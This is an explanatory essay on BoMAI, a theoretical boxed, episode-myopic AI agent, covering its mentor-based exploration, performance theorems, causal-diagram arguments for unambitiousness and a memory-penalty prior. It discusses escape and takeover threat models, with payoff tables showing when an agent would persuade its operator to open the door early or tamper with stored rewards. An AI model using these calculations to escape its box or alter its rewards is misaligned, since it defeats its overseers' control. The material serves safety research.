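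$$\mathrm{IG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum w_{\text{after}} \log \frac{w_{\text{after}}}{w_{\text{now}}}\right]$$

The sum runs over every pairing of a world-model with a hypothesis about the mentor. The probability of exploring is then

$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\; \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designers choose.

Suppose only two hypotheses remain, each with a weight of 0.5, and an episode under the mentor would reveal which is true. The expected information gain is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If $\eta = 0.5$, the agent calls the mentor with probability 0.35. Once one hypothesis has a weight of 0.99, there is much less to learn, so the gain falls to 0.056 and the probability to 0.028.

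A human mentor does the exploring because the alternatives are either weak or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues note that random exploration sometimes works in simple, unchanging environments but fails in general ones. More systematic curiosity is unsafe. In the forum discussion, Cohen said that a curious enough agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this isn't a strange cheat code. A sensible mentor avoids such experiments.

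### What the agent learns

Four theorems describe how well BoMAI performs. They assume that the true environment $\mu$ is among its world-models and that the mentor's true policy is among its hypotheses about the mentor. They also require the prior weights to have finite entropy, which means that the agent's total initial uncertainty is finite. In words, Cohen and colleagues prove that:

1. The expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities, over all episodes, is finite.
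2. The agent's predictions of what would happen in an episode under the mentor approach the true probabilities.
3. Its predictions of what would happen under its own reward-maximising policy also approach the true probabilities.
4. In the limit, its expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's would be.

The last three hold with probability 1.

The first theorem relies on the agent having only a finite amount to learn. In each episode, the agent calls the mentor with probability $p_{\text{exp}}$, and if it does, it expects to gain $\mathrm{IG}$ in information. Its expected gain per episode is therefore at least $p_{\text{exp}} \times \mathrm{IG}$. The exploration rule guarantees that $\mathrm{IG} \geq p_{\text{exp}}/\eta$, so this expected gain is at least $p_{\text{exp}}^2/\eta$. Under the agent's own beliefs, the expected gains over all episodes add up to at most its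 initial entropy, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, so the sum of $p_{\text{exp}}^2$ over all episodes is at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$.

That calculation averages over everything the agent considers possible, and the truth may have been only a small part of this. Dividing by the prior weight of the truth corrects for it:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_{\text{exp}}^2 \;\leq\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

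This bound is finite but can be enormous. If the true environment had a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the factor $1/w(\mu)$ alone would exceed $10^{300}$. The theorem therefore gives no practical estimate of how long the mentor will be busy.

The agent may keep calling the mentor forever, even if the squares of its exploration probabilities have a finite sum. For example, if the exploration probability in episode $i$ were $1/i$, the squares would have a finite sum but the probabilities would not, so the agent would keep calling the mentor, though more and more rarely. The expected number of calls in the first million episodes would be about 14. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, or that its owners could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the agent's performance.

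The second theorem follows from the first. If the agent's predictions about the mentor's episodes stayed wrong by some fixed amount, it would keep expecting to learn from them, so its exploration probability would keep returning to some level above zero. The first theorem rules this out. The third theorem adapts Hutter's earlier result that the most probable hypothesis eventually predicts well if the true hypothesis had a positive prior weight.

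The fourth then takes only a few steps. Write $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in an episode according to model $\nu$. In late episodes,

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi^*}_{\hat\nu} \;\geq\; V^{\pi^h}_{\hat\nu} \approx V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}$$

The two approximations hold because the model predicts both policies accurately, and the inequality holds because the agent picked $\pi^*$ as the best policy according to that model. As exploration dies away, BoMAI's behaviour approaches $\pi^*$.

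The theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will do as well as its mentor, whoever that is. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because it holds for whatever task the operator rewards. They expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, since it would learn everything it could from its observations and people don't come close to doing that, but this is speculation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the forum discussion that the system produces answers that look good to a human but may not be good.

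BoMAI is also a purely theoretical agent. Its world-models have to include a simulation of the entire world, alongside a vast number of alternatives, so no computer could run it. Its designers hope that practical systems could one day copy the features that make it unambitious. None of the four theorems depends on the room or the door. They would hold equally well for an agent with unrestricted internet access, so any safety has to come from something other than the theorems.

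### The diagram, arrow by arrow

Cohen and colleagues' informal argument for unambitiousness has four steps:

1. BoMAI selects actions only to maximise the reward of its current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has already received all the episode's rewards.
4. Affecting the outside world in any particular way is therefore not instrumentally useful to it.

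The causal influence diagram makes this precise. One use that Cohen proposed for BoMAI makes the arrows easier to follow. An eminent cancer researcher goes into the room and asks for a research proposal, then leaves and tests it, and comes back having learned something even if it failed. A simplified diagram of two successive episodes has these arrows:

| Arrow | What happens |
|---|---|
| Outside world before episode 1 → room in episode 1 | The researcher comes in with a question and some knowledge |
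| Action in episode 1 → room in episode 1 | The researcher reads the proposal on the screen |
| Room in episode 1 → observation and reward in episode 1 | The researcher types a reply and a reward |
| Observation and reward → later actions | The agent remembers them when it acts |
| Room in episode 1 → outside world after episode 1 | The researcher leaves and tests the proposal |
| Outside world before episode 1 → outside world after episode 1 | Everyone else carries on with their lives |
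| Outside world after episode 1 → room in episode 2 | The researcher returns with the results |
| Room in episode 2 → reward in episode 2 | The researcher judges the next proposal |

In the full diagram, the arrows between actions, room, observations and rewards repeat at every step of an episode. The room and the outside world influence each other only between episodes.

While BoMAI is choosing actions in episode 1, the utility nodes are the rewards of episode 1. It would have an instrumental control incentive on the outside world only if a directed path ran from an action, through the outside world, to one of those rewards. The first half of the path exists, because the proposal affects the researcher, who then goes out into the world. But every arrow from that later outside world leads to something even later, such as the room in episode 2. No path leads back to the rewards of episode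 1, so BoMAI has no such incentive.

The path continues to the rewards of episode 2, and the agent's actions in episode 1 could affect them. For example, it could persuade the researcher to send in a more generous operator next time. This would be worthwhile for an agent that counted both episodes, but BoMAI gives episode 2's rewards no weight when it acts in episode 1. It does count them once episode 2 begins, but by then it is too late to influence the choice of operator.

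The proof that the graphical test is sound covers only diagrams with a single decision, but BoMAI acts many times in an episode. Cohen observed in the forum discussion that BoMAI would act the same way whether it worked out its whole policy at the start or calculated each action as it went. We can therefore treat the choice of a policy for the episode as one decision, so the proof applies directly.

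The same test shows that BoMAI does have a reason to influence the operator inside the room, because a path runs from its actions, through the operator's state of mind, to its reward. This incentive leads it to do useful work. Cohen and colleagues conclude that any power BoMAI would seek would be limited to the box.

The missing path also limits how useful the agent is. The researcher gives the reward before testing the proposal in the laboratory, so the result of the test can't affect the reward. BoMAI therefore has a reason to be right only to the extent that the researcher can tell before the test. An agent rewarded for the laboratory result would have a stronger reason to be right, but also a reason to influence what happens in the laboratory.

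### Why the agent needs both the box and the short horizon

The sealed room and the short horizon each remove a path that the other would leave open. If BoMAI also counted the rewards of episode 2, the path through the outside world would reach a utility node even in a perfectly sealed room. If the room leaked, a message sent early in an episode could cause an event outside that raised the reward later in the same episode, even if the agent counted only that episode's rewards.

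A commenter on the forum post doubted that both were needed, arguing that either the AI doesn't want to get out, so the box needn't be secure, or it can't get out, so the AI needn't be safe. Cohen rejected the first half because, in his view, the agent lacks goals in the outside world if and only if the box is secure. This seems right, since the wall helps make outside influence useless to the agent as well as harder to achieve.

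The value of control shows whether a part of the design removes BoMAI's reason to influence the outside world or only its opportunity. Control over the outside world after the episode is worth nothing to BoMAI because its total reward would stay the same however it rearranged the world, just as Mr Jones had no use for healthy grass once he had sold the house. Control before the episode would be worth something, since it could provide a more generous operator, but no action can change the past.

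While the door is shut, however, BoMAI would benefit from contacting someone outside who could break in and make the operator enter higher rewards, and only the walls prevent this. During an episode, then, BoMAI is like Jones with his burst pipe, who would use any new means of influence. BoMAI lacks a reason to escape only as long as the walls close off every channel.

The argument doesn't depend on keeping the agent ignorant of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that this world exists without observing it directly, because operators are different when they come back.

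Another commenter asked whether the agents of successive episodes might cooperate without communicating. The agent in episode 117 could reason that the agents in episodes 116 and 118 think exactly as it does, and trade rewards with them. Cohen answered that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist. Its planning assumes that a policy affects the world only through the actions it produces, so it would expect no gain from such a trade.

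The room and the door rule could also make other designs less ambitious. In AI debate, a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Cohen argued that either debater would have an incentive to get the judge to build another AI, which would take over the world and settle the debate in that debater's favour. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest sealing both debaters in a room with the judge and counting the debate as a loss for both if the door opens early.

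### Why facts from outside are useless too

An agent might have a reason to get the door open just to gain information, even if it has no reason to change anything outside. For example, a laboratory result could show which of two proposals is better, and the agent might expect a higher reward if it knew.

Information has value only if it arrives before a decision it can improve, and only if that decision can still affect a reward that counts. Neither condition holds after the button is pressed. The agent's remaining observations are empty, so it receives no new information during the episode. Its remaining rewards are 0 whatever it does, so even a complete description of the outside world would have no value to it.

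The laboratory result may well help BoMAI in episode 2, when the researcher returns and types it in. But during episode 1, BoMAI gives no weight to its performance in episode 2, so it has no reason to send the researcher out to fetch the result. Only the exploration rule takes into account the benefit of learning for later episodes, and the mentor chooses the actions whenever that rule triggers an exploratory episode.

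### The same escape over two horizons

Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.8 at each. If the door stays shut, BoMAI gets a total of 8. If it persuades the operator to leave after three steps, it gets $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, because the other seven rewards are 0. Nothing the operator does outside, even seizing power on BoMAI's behalf, changes that total, so no plan for using the operator there can make up the loss of 5.6.

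Now suppose another agent in the same room also counts a million later steps. Each would normally earn 0.8, but opening the door now gives it a 1% chance of gaining control of its reward and raising every later one to 1. If the attempt fails, the later steps still earn 0.8. Its expected gain is

$$0.01 \times 0.2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 2{,}000$$

and it loses the same 5.6 from the current episode. The expected totals are:

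| Agent | Door stays shut | Door opens after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| BoMAI, counting this episode | 8 | 2.4 |
| Agent also counting a million later steps | 800,008 | 802,002.4 |

If the agent counts a million later steps, trying to escape is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 1 in 36,000. If the chance of success is 1%, trying is worthwhile when the agent counts more than 2,800 later steps. So an agent doesn't need to be confident or plan very far ahead for escape to be attractive.

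These thresholds assume that the agent loses little reward if an attempt fails. If a failed attempt led to a permanent shutdown, the long-horizon agent would need about an 80% chance of success to try it, much as with the 1,000-step seizure of the reward process. BoMAI makes the same choice however likely the attempt is to succeed.

Opening the door early would lose BoMAI reward, but it may be able to influence the outside world without losing any. Suppose two answers would both earn the full 8, and one of them would also lead the operator to do something drastic after leaving. BoMAI gets the same reward either way, so it has no reason to prefer or avoid the drastic answer. Its algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, so it could give that answer even though the diagram shows no incentive to do so.

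### What the conclusion depends on

The claim that BoMAI has no reason to escape its box, and is safer as a result, uses these premises:

1. The agent really does choose its actions to maximise the expected reward of the current episode, and evaluates them only by what they cause.
2. No influence passes between the room and the outside world while the door is shut, which requires the three physical assumptions to hold and the builders to make no mistakes.
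3. The door can't open until the episode is over, and every step that was left has a reward of 0.
4. Nothing that happens afterwards can change the rewards that count for that episode, including any record of them in the computer's memory.
5. The agent's own world-model agrees with the diagram on these points, because the agent plans with its model and not with the real world.
6. An agent with no reason to influence the outside world is unlikely to do serious harm there by accident, through what it says to the operator.

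## Why is a harmless diagram not enough?

BoMAI's causal influence diagram describes its real situation, but BoMAI plans with its world-model, which can be wrong about where reward comes from. The diagram can therefore show only that BoMAI is what Cohen and colleagues call properly unambitious. To be actually unambitious, BoMAI must also have no instrumental control incentive on the outside world within its own world-model. We can picture a second diagram with the same nodes but with the arrows BoMAI believes in. The graphical test works on both diagrams, but only the second can be used to predict what BoMAI will try to do.

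An agent's beliefs about its box can be wrong in either direction. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* wondered whether designers could get some of the benefit from belief alone, with a box that doesn't work. An agent that wrongly believed its box was sealed would have no reason to look for a gap, at least until a leak changed its rewards and gave it evidence against the belief. The opposite error is more dangerous. An agent that wrongly expects outside help to raise its reward would gain nothing from that help, but it could do a lot of damage by sending the operator out to provide it.

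BoMAI has to learn its world-model, so its early beliefs may be wrong about almost anything. The theorems on its performance address part of this problem by showing that its predictions approach the truth for the mentor's policy and its own. But this convergence doesn't guarantee that BoMAI will eventually be unambitious. Cohen and colleagues found a counterexample, which Cohen said in the forum discussion had taken him months to notice.

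### Two accounts of where reward comes from

By the time the door opens, the operator has given all the episode's rewards, and the diagram treats them as fixed. But the computer stores them in silicon, which Cohen and colleagues call "a famously mutable substrate". A capable agent might wonder what would happen if it tricked the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that altered the memory cells holding those rewards. Its answer depends on its world-model. Two candidates matter here:

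- In the operator model, the reward for a step is the number the operator enters.
- In the memory model, the reward for a step is the number that the computer's memory ends up holding for it.

As long as nobody alters the memory, it holds what the operator entered, so the two models give the same probability to everything that happens. The thought experiment with the camera and the magic box had the same structure, except that the agent could test its hypotheses with a sheet of paper. Testing these two models would require somebody to tamper with the computer.

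### Why experience does not separate them

Bayes' rule shows how the evidence bears on the two models. Write $\nu_{\text{op}}$ for the operator model, $\nu_{\text{mem}}$ for the memory model and $h$ for the history so far. The odds between them are

$$\frac{w(\nu_{\text{op}} \mid h)}{w(\nu_{\text{mem}} \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu_{\text{op}})}{w(\nu_{\text{mem}})} \times \frac{\nu_{\text{op}}(h)}{\nu_{\text{mem}}(h)}$$

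Suppose these are the only two models, with prior weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that both give a probability of 0.2 to what happens in the first episode. The new weight of the operator model is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.6$$

The last fraction in the formula for the odds equals 1 for every untampered history, so the odds are still 60 to 40 after a million such episodes. Ordinary learning works very well when models disagree even slightly. If the memory model had given each episode a probability 1% lower than the operator model did, the odds after 1,000 episodes would be about 35,000 to 1 in favor of the operator model.

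BoMAI's exploration doesn't help either. BoMAI calls the mentor when it expects to learn something, but a sensible mentor won't tamper with the memory. This caution makes exploration safe, but it means that an episode under the mentor would also leave the weights at 0.6 and 0.4. The expected information gain on this question is therefore zero, and BoMAI may stop exploring while it still gives a weight of 0.4 to a false account of its own reward.

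### How an outside plan comes to look worthwhile

Consider again an episode of ten steps in which honest work earns 0.8 per step. BoMAI could instead spend one step, for no reward, persuading the operator to alter the memory after leaving, so that it holds a 1 for all ten steps. Or it could send the operator out to do this after only three steps. Suppose BoMAI gives either attempt a 50% chance of success. Its expected totals for the episode are:

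| Plan | Operator model | Memory model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work for all ten steps | 8 | 8 |
| Nine steps of honest work, one of persuasion | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Operator leaves after three steps to alter the memory | 2.4 | 6.2 |

Honest work is best under the operator model, but under the memory model the best plan is to spend a step on persuasion, as long as the chance of success is above about 29%. Sending the operator out early would need a chance of about 74%.

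BoMAI's short horizon does not prevent this. The horizon means that only rewards for the current episode count, but the altered numbers are rewards for that episode, even though they are altered after the door opens. In the diagram of what the agent believes, a directed path runs from its action, through the operator and the outside world, to the computer's memory and then to a reward that counts. The agent therefore has the instrumental control incentive that the true diagram rules out.

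BoMAI plans with only the highest-weighted model, so it works honestly at odds of 60 to 40 in favour of the operator model but would plan with the memory model if the odds were reversed. Episodes without tampering can't change which model has more weight, so BoMAI's behaviour depends on the prior weights. An agent that averaged over both models, as AIXI does, could try persuasion even when the operator model had more weight. At odds of 60 to 40, it would do so if it thought the chance of success was above about 71%.

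Cohen and colleagues conclude informally from the example that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram don't immediately show that an agent in that situation will behave "nicely". They treat the world-model as a black box, because it need not represent the state of the world in any form that a person would recognise. Designers therefore can't simply search it for the unwanted arrow.

### Would a failed attempt correct the agent?

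A commenter in the forum discussion argued that the problem would eventually go away because BoMAI can act on a false model only finitely many times. Whenever BoMAI acts on the memory model, the two models predict different outcomes, and the false one tends to lose weight.

Suppose the memory model leads by 60 to 40 and BoMAI tries persuasion, expecting it to work with probability 0.5. The operator goes home and touches nothing. The operator model had given this outcome a probability of 1, so the odds between the operator model and the memory model go from 40 to 60 to

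$$40 \times 1 : 60 \times 0.5 = 40 : 30$$

A single failure has put the operator model in the lead, and BoMAI goes back to honest work.

Cohen accepted the reasoning but wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. He described the commenter's approach as trial and error with unsafe policies. That seems a good reason to reject it as a safety argument, because even a finite number of attempts may include one that does irreversible harm.

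A successful attempt might also lead BoMAI to favor the wrong model. If BoMAI later learned from a record in which every reward had become a 1, the memory model would fit that record much better than the operator model would. The safety proof excludes this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer.

### What on-policy accuracy leaves open

An agent's off-policy predictions are about actions it could take but doesn't. Cohen said in the forum discussion that these predictions "don't get tested". BoMAI's theorems guarantee that its predictions eventually become accurate for its own policy and the mentor's, but they don't rule out false beliefs about an escape plan that neither carries out.

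The same problem arises outside computer memory. If Mr Jones has watered his healthy lawn every day for years, he can't find out whether the grass needs the water by continuing to water it every day, just as the lawn survey couldn't show whether sprinklers work.

False off-policy beliefs can also make an agent too timid. The commenter pointed out that a bad model may predict low rewards for a good plan, so the agent never tries it or discovers the mistake. If the mentor uses the plan, exploration will correct the belief. But the theorems don't guarantee that BoMAI will discover a better plan that the mentor never uses. The errors that matter for safety are optimistic ones, where the agent expects an untried plan to bring more reward than it would.

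### Must a capable agent learn the right model?

Perhaps an agent can't become very capable without learning how its environment really works. If so, capability might rule out false models such as the memory model. Several theorems connect competence with knowledge in this way, but only under certain conditions.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes there. These changes are local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, and random mixtures of such interventions. If the agent chooses optimally under every such change, then in almost all environments its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its utility. If it falls slightly short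 of the optimum, the reconstruction error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

A simple case shows how choices can reveal knowledge. Suppose someone carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 50%. An experimenter forces rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the person starts to carry the umbrella at $q = 0.375$, the natural chance of rain, $r$, must satisfy

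$$0.375 + 0.625\,r = 0.5$$

so $r = 0.2$. Someone who always switches at the right point must have the right value of $r$. The proof uses switching points of this kind to recover a whole causal model.

BoMAI falls outside the theorem because its actions affect its reward through the operator. The theorem covers only unmediated decisions, where the agent's choice doesn't affect its utility through the environment. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to mediated decisions, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends it this way.

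The theorem's robustness requirement is a more basic obstacle. BoMAI only has to do well in the room as it is, not when the memory changes. Richens and Everitt also note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. The theorem therefore means that an agent with only untampered data has no guarantee of the required robustness, not that it will find the right model.

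Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced adaptation to changed environments with competence at many goals. Their method gives the agent either-or tasks. For example, it must visit a certain state and take a certain action there $n$ times, after committing itself to one of two outcomes: a particular result follows at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the agent changes its commitment reveals how likely it has learned that result to be. BoMAI doesn't clearly meet any of the main conditions:

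- The agent observes the complete state of its environment. BoMAI sees only what the operator types.
- The environment has finitely many states, and its probabilities don't change over time. BoMAI's world-models can depend on the whole history.
- Every state is reachable from every other. In the real world, some events, such as the operator's death, are irreversible.
- The agent is competent at a varied set of goals with several stages. BoMAI has a single goal, the current episode's reward.

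Even where the conditions hold, the agent may know little about rare events. If the true probability of a transition is $P$, the agent can achieve goals with up to $n$ stages, and its success rate is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $n = 51$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.11. For a transition with probability 0.001, it is about 0.0067, nearly seven times that probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while treating the transition as impossible, or as more than seven times as likely as it is. Successful tampering with a computer's memory might well be a transition this unlikely.

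Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. It recovered fairly accurate models on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But these agents had learned from data in which actions were random, which is in effect the kind of experiment that BoMAI's mentor is supposed to avoid.

The same paper proves that an agent need not learn any world-model if it is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step. Richens and colleagues call such agents myopic. BoMAI plans over a whole episode, so this exemption doesn't apply to it unless its episodes last one step, and in any case it has an explicit world-model by design. It remains open which world-model BoMAI will plan with. This depends on causal arrows that a general agent might not know. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every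 goal in their class without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that may not see everything and may act at random. This brings the theorem closer to BoMAI, but the goals still refer to the true states of the world, which the agent may be unable to see. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. BoMAI's reward is one of its observations, and the operator and memory models predict the same observations until somebody tampers.

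*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to a general answer. It shows that to perform well on average over a set of prediction tasks, an agent that sees only part of its environment must draw the distinctions those tasks test. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. Rare tests also have very little effect on average performance. If one task in a million concerned altered memory, an agent that failed every such task would raise its average shortfall by at most one millionth.

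These theorems therefore narrow the gap only for agents that face the relevant tests, and a boxed agent should never face a test that involves real tampering. Staged tampering might not help, because if the altered numbers stayed in the record that BoMAI learns from, they would support the memory model. The remaining option is to adjust the prior weights. Cohen and colleagues propose a prior that gives less weight to models like the memory model from the start.

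## Can the agent be made to learn a harmless world-model?

BoMAI's designers can't just give it the operator model, because that model has to describe a whole world. They need a general rule for setting the prior weights, and Cohen and colleagues chose one based on how much memory a model uses during an episode.

### A machine with two phases

In the 2021 version of BoMAI, every world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. At any moment it is in one of a finite number of internal states, and the state and the symbols it reads determine what it does next. Each machine has five tapes:

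- an action tape, from which it reads BoMAI's actions in order;
- a noise tape of random bits, which lets it make probabilistic predictions;
- an output tape, on which it writes observations and rewards;
- a bounded work tape with $\ell$ cells;
- an unbounded work tape.

The machine alternates between two phases. In the episode phase, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards, but it can't move along the unbounded tape, so it has to compute on the $\ell$ bounded cells. After processing all $m$ actions of the episode, it enters the inter-episode phase, where it can use any amount of the unbounded tape but can't write any output. This phase ends when it reads the first action of the next episode.

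The operator model fits this design well. Between episodes, it can use the unbounded tape to compute what has happened in the outside world, and then copy the state of the room onto the bounded tape. During the episode, it simulates only the room. Outside events can't affect the room before the door opens, so the model can compute them after the episode.

The memory model has to write the reward for step 3 before it reads the action for step 4. In this model, that reward depends on what the operator does to the computer after leaving, so the model has to simulate the operator's departure and everything relevant that follows, on the same bounded tape it uses to simulate the room. It also has to predict BoMAI's remaining actions in the episode, since these may affect what the operator does later.

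The memory penalty works only because the room is sealed. If outside events could affect the room during an episode, an accurate model would have to simulate them too, and the penalty would count against that model.

### Penalising memory

Cohen and colleagues measure the memory available to a model within an episode as

$$\mathrm{Space}(\nu) = \ell + \log_2 S$$

where $S$ is the number of internal states. States count because a machine can use them to store information, and doubling their number is equivalent to adding one cell. The prior weight of the model is then

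$$w(\nu) \propto \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\mathrm{Space}(\nu)}$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states and $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The fraction favours machines with few states, which have simpler rules. The factor $\beta^{\mathrm{Space}(\nu)}$ is the penalty on memory, and it becomes more severe as $\beta$ gets smaller.

Suppose the memory model needs 50 more cells than the operator model, but its rules happen to be simpler, so that the fraction is 100 times larger for it. The odds between them at the start depend on $\beta$:

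| $\beta$ | Penalty for 50 extra cells | Starting odds, operator model to memory model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 to 61 |
| 0.9 | 0.0052 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | $8.9 \times 10^{-16}$ | about $10^{13}$ to 1 |

Untampered episodes never change these odds, so BoMAI would keep the wrong model under a mild penalty and the right one under a severe penalty. The designers don't need to know in advance which model is dangerous, as long as that model uses more memory.

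### When a world-model counts as benign

To prove a general result, Cohen and colleagues had to define what it means for a black-box model to contain a harmful belief. A reward inside a Turing machine is only a string of bits, so nothing the operator does outside can literally cause it. They solved this problem by comparing the model's output with real quantities.

A real-world feature is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world. One example is the reward the operator entered for this step. A world-model $\nu$ *models* the feature $F$ if, for every possible sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probability distribution that $F$ would have if BoMAI took those actions in the real world. The feature must have a value at least once between any two consecutive actions. Maximising reward according to $\nu$ is then the same as maximising $F$ in the real world.

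A world-model is *benign* if it models some feature whose value in episode $i$ doesn't depend on outside events caused by the actions of episode $i$. The operator model is benign because its feature is the number the operator enters. The memory model isn't, because its feature is the number the computer ends up storing, which the operator could change from outside. A model whose rewards match no recognisable feature isn't benign either.

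These definitions assume that "the state of the world" has a precise meaning. Cohen and colleagues leave that meaning to metaphysics and say that a full formalisation would be an enormous project, though possible in principle.

The other definition concerns accuracy. A world-model $\nu$ is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after episode $i$ if

$$d\big(\mathrm{P}^{\pi}_{\mu}(\cdot \mid h_{<i}),\; \mathrm{P}^{\pi}_{\nu}(\cdot \mid h_{<i})\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

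where $\mu$ is the true environment, $\pi$ is the policy that picks the actions and $h_{<i}$ is the history before episode $i$. The total variation distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. This includes events arbitrarily far in the future. If a model is perfect except that it will certainly be wrong about one reward in episode 1,000,000, its distance from the truth today is 1, the maximum possible.

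### The assumption and the proof

The safety proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that for sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, with probability 1, in every episode $i$, any world-model that is both non-benign and $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after $i$ uses more space than $\mu$. The intuition is that an accurate model must simulate the room anyway, and simulating outside events as well takes extra memory.

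From this, Cohen and colleagues prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \mathrm{P}\big[\exists i_0 \;\forall i > i_0 :\; \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big] = 1$$

Here $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the model that BoMAI plans with in episode $i$. The proof has four steps:

1. With probability 1, $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ eventually becomes and stays $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy. This is Hutter's convergence result again, and it requires the true environment to be among BoMAI's world-models.
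2. If $\beta$ is small enough, $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ very probably ends up using no more space than $\mu$. This also requires $\mu$ to be among the models, and therefore to need only a fixed amount of memory in every episode.
3. By the Space Requirements Assumption, a non-benign model that is this accurate uses more space than $\mu$.
4. A non-benign $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ in a late episode would therefore use more space than $\mu$ and also no more space than $\mu$, which is impossible.

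The sealed room matters to the definition of benign, because that definition relies on which events depend on which in the true causal diagram. The proof also assumes throughout that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Step 2 depends on $\beta$. Let $\rho$ be the weighted average of all the models that use more space than $\mu$. One of these models can become BoMAI's top model only if the ratio $\rho(h)/\mu(h)$ grows large enough to cancel $\mu$'s lead in the prior. But when $\mu$ is true, the expected value of this ratio is never above 1, and the probability that it ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. The designers can make $\mu$'s lead as large as they like by reducing $\beta$. If $\mu$ starts with 1,000 times the weight of all the larger models combined, the chance that any of them ever overtakes it is at most 0.1%.

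Cohen and colleagues need this bound only for overtaking infinitely often, but it holds for overtaking even once. So if $\beta$ is small enough, BoMAI probably never plans with a model larger than $\mu$, even in its first episode. The theorem includes "eventually" because BoMAI needs time to find an accurate model, and the Space Requirements Assumption covers only accurate models.

### What "probably" and "eventually" leave unprotected

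The designers first pick an acceptable probability of failure, and the theorem then guarantees that some $\beta$ achieves it. The theorem does not guarantee that any single $\beta$ makes the probability of failure zero. Failure here means that BoMAI keeps returning to non-benign models forever. The theorem in the 2019 version by Cohen and colleagues was stronger in this respect, because it showed that failure has probability zero for every sufficiently small $\beta$, but it needed more assumptions.

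The designers can't work out from the theorem how small $\beta$ has to be either, because that depends on the unknown true environment. A rough calculation from the formula for the prior suggests that it may have to be extremely small. There are $N_S$ models with as many states as $\mu$ and one more cell, and together they have $\beta N_S$ times the weight of $\mu$. For the proof to give $\mu$ a 1,000-fold lead over them, $\beta$ must be below $1/(1{,}000\,N_S)$. If the true environment needed only 1,000 states, $N_S$ would be at least $2^{1000}$, and $\beta$ would have to be below about $10^{-304}$.

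A $\beta$ that small would also make the performance guarantees much weaker. The bound on exploration has the prior weight of the truth, $w(\mu)$, in its denominator, and $w(\mu)$ contains the factor $\beta^{\mathrm{Space}(\mu)}$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore raises the number of mentor-led episodes the bound allows. These are worst-case bounds, so an actual run might go much better, but nobody has shown that it would.

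The theorem doesn't specify how large $i_0$ is, and nothing in BoMAI's behaviour would show that $i_0$ had passed. In the discussion below *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai asked for a concrete bound, and noted that even this might be only of academic interest if a single bad episode could lead to disaster. Cohen had no bound to offer, and agreed that the paper hadn't stated its assumption that nothing goes irreversibly wrong before $i_0$.

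Christiano thought this made the theorem less informative than it looked. He argued that BoMAI can act on a false model only finitely many times, so a theorem about the limit doesn't need a special device against the memory model. Cohen was aiming for something stronger than the theorem, and Christiano doubted that the design achieved it, since many things besides memory could cause the same kind of trouble. Cohen replied that his proof makes BoMAI's off-policy predictions harmless without anyone having to test them. This seems a fair reply about the memory model, but it doesn't cover the period before BoMAI's model is accurate.

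For that period, Cohen suggested that the mentor could control the first $E$ episodes. He argued that if $E were large enough, any later malign model would have to be inaccurate, so BoMAI, like a self-driving car, would be dangerous only if it were confused. He admitted that a larger $E$ wouldn't close the gap between the end of those episodes and the point at which the model becomes accurate for BoMAI's own policy, because that point would move later too. He couldn't think of a model that was both plausible and dangerous in this gap, but he gave this little weight, since he had also failed to think of the memory model at first.

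"Confused" is also misleading. Because $\varepsilon$-accuracy covers the whole future, a model can fail the test even if every prediction so far was correct. A program that predicted perfectly for 10,000 episodes and then changed its behaviour would count as inaccurate from the beginning.

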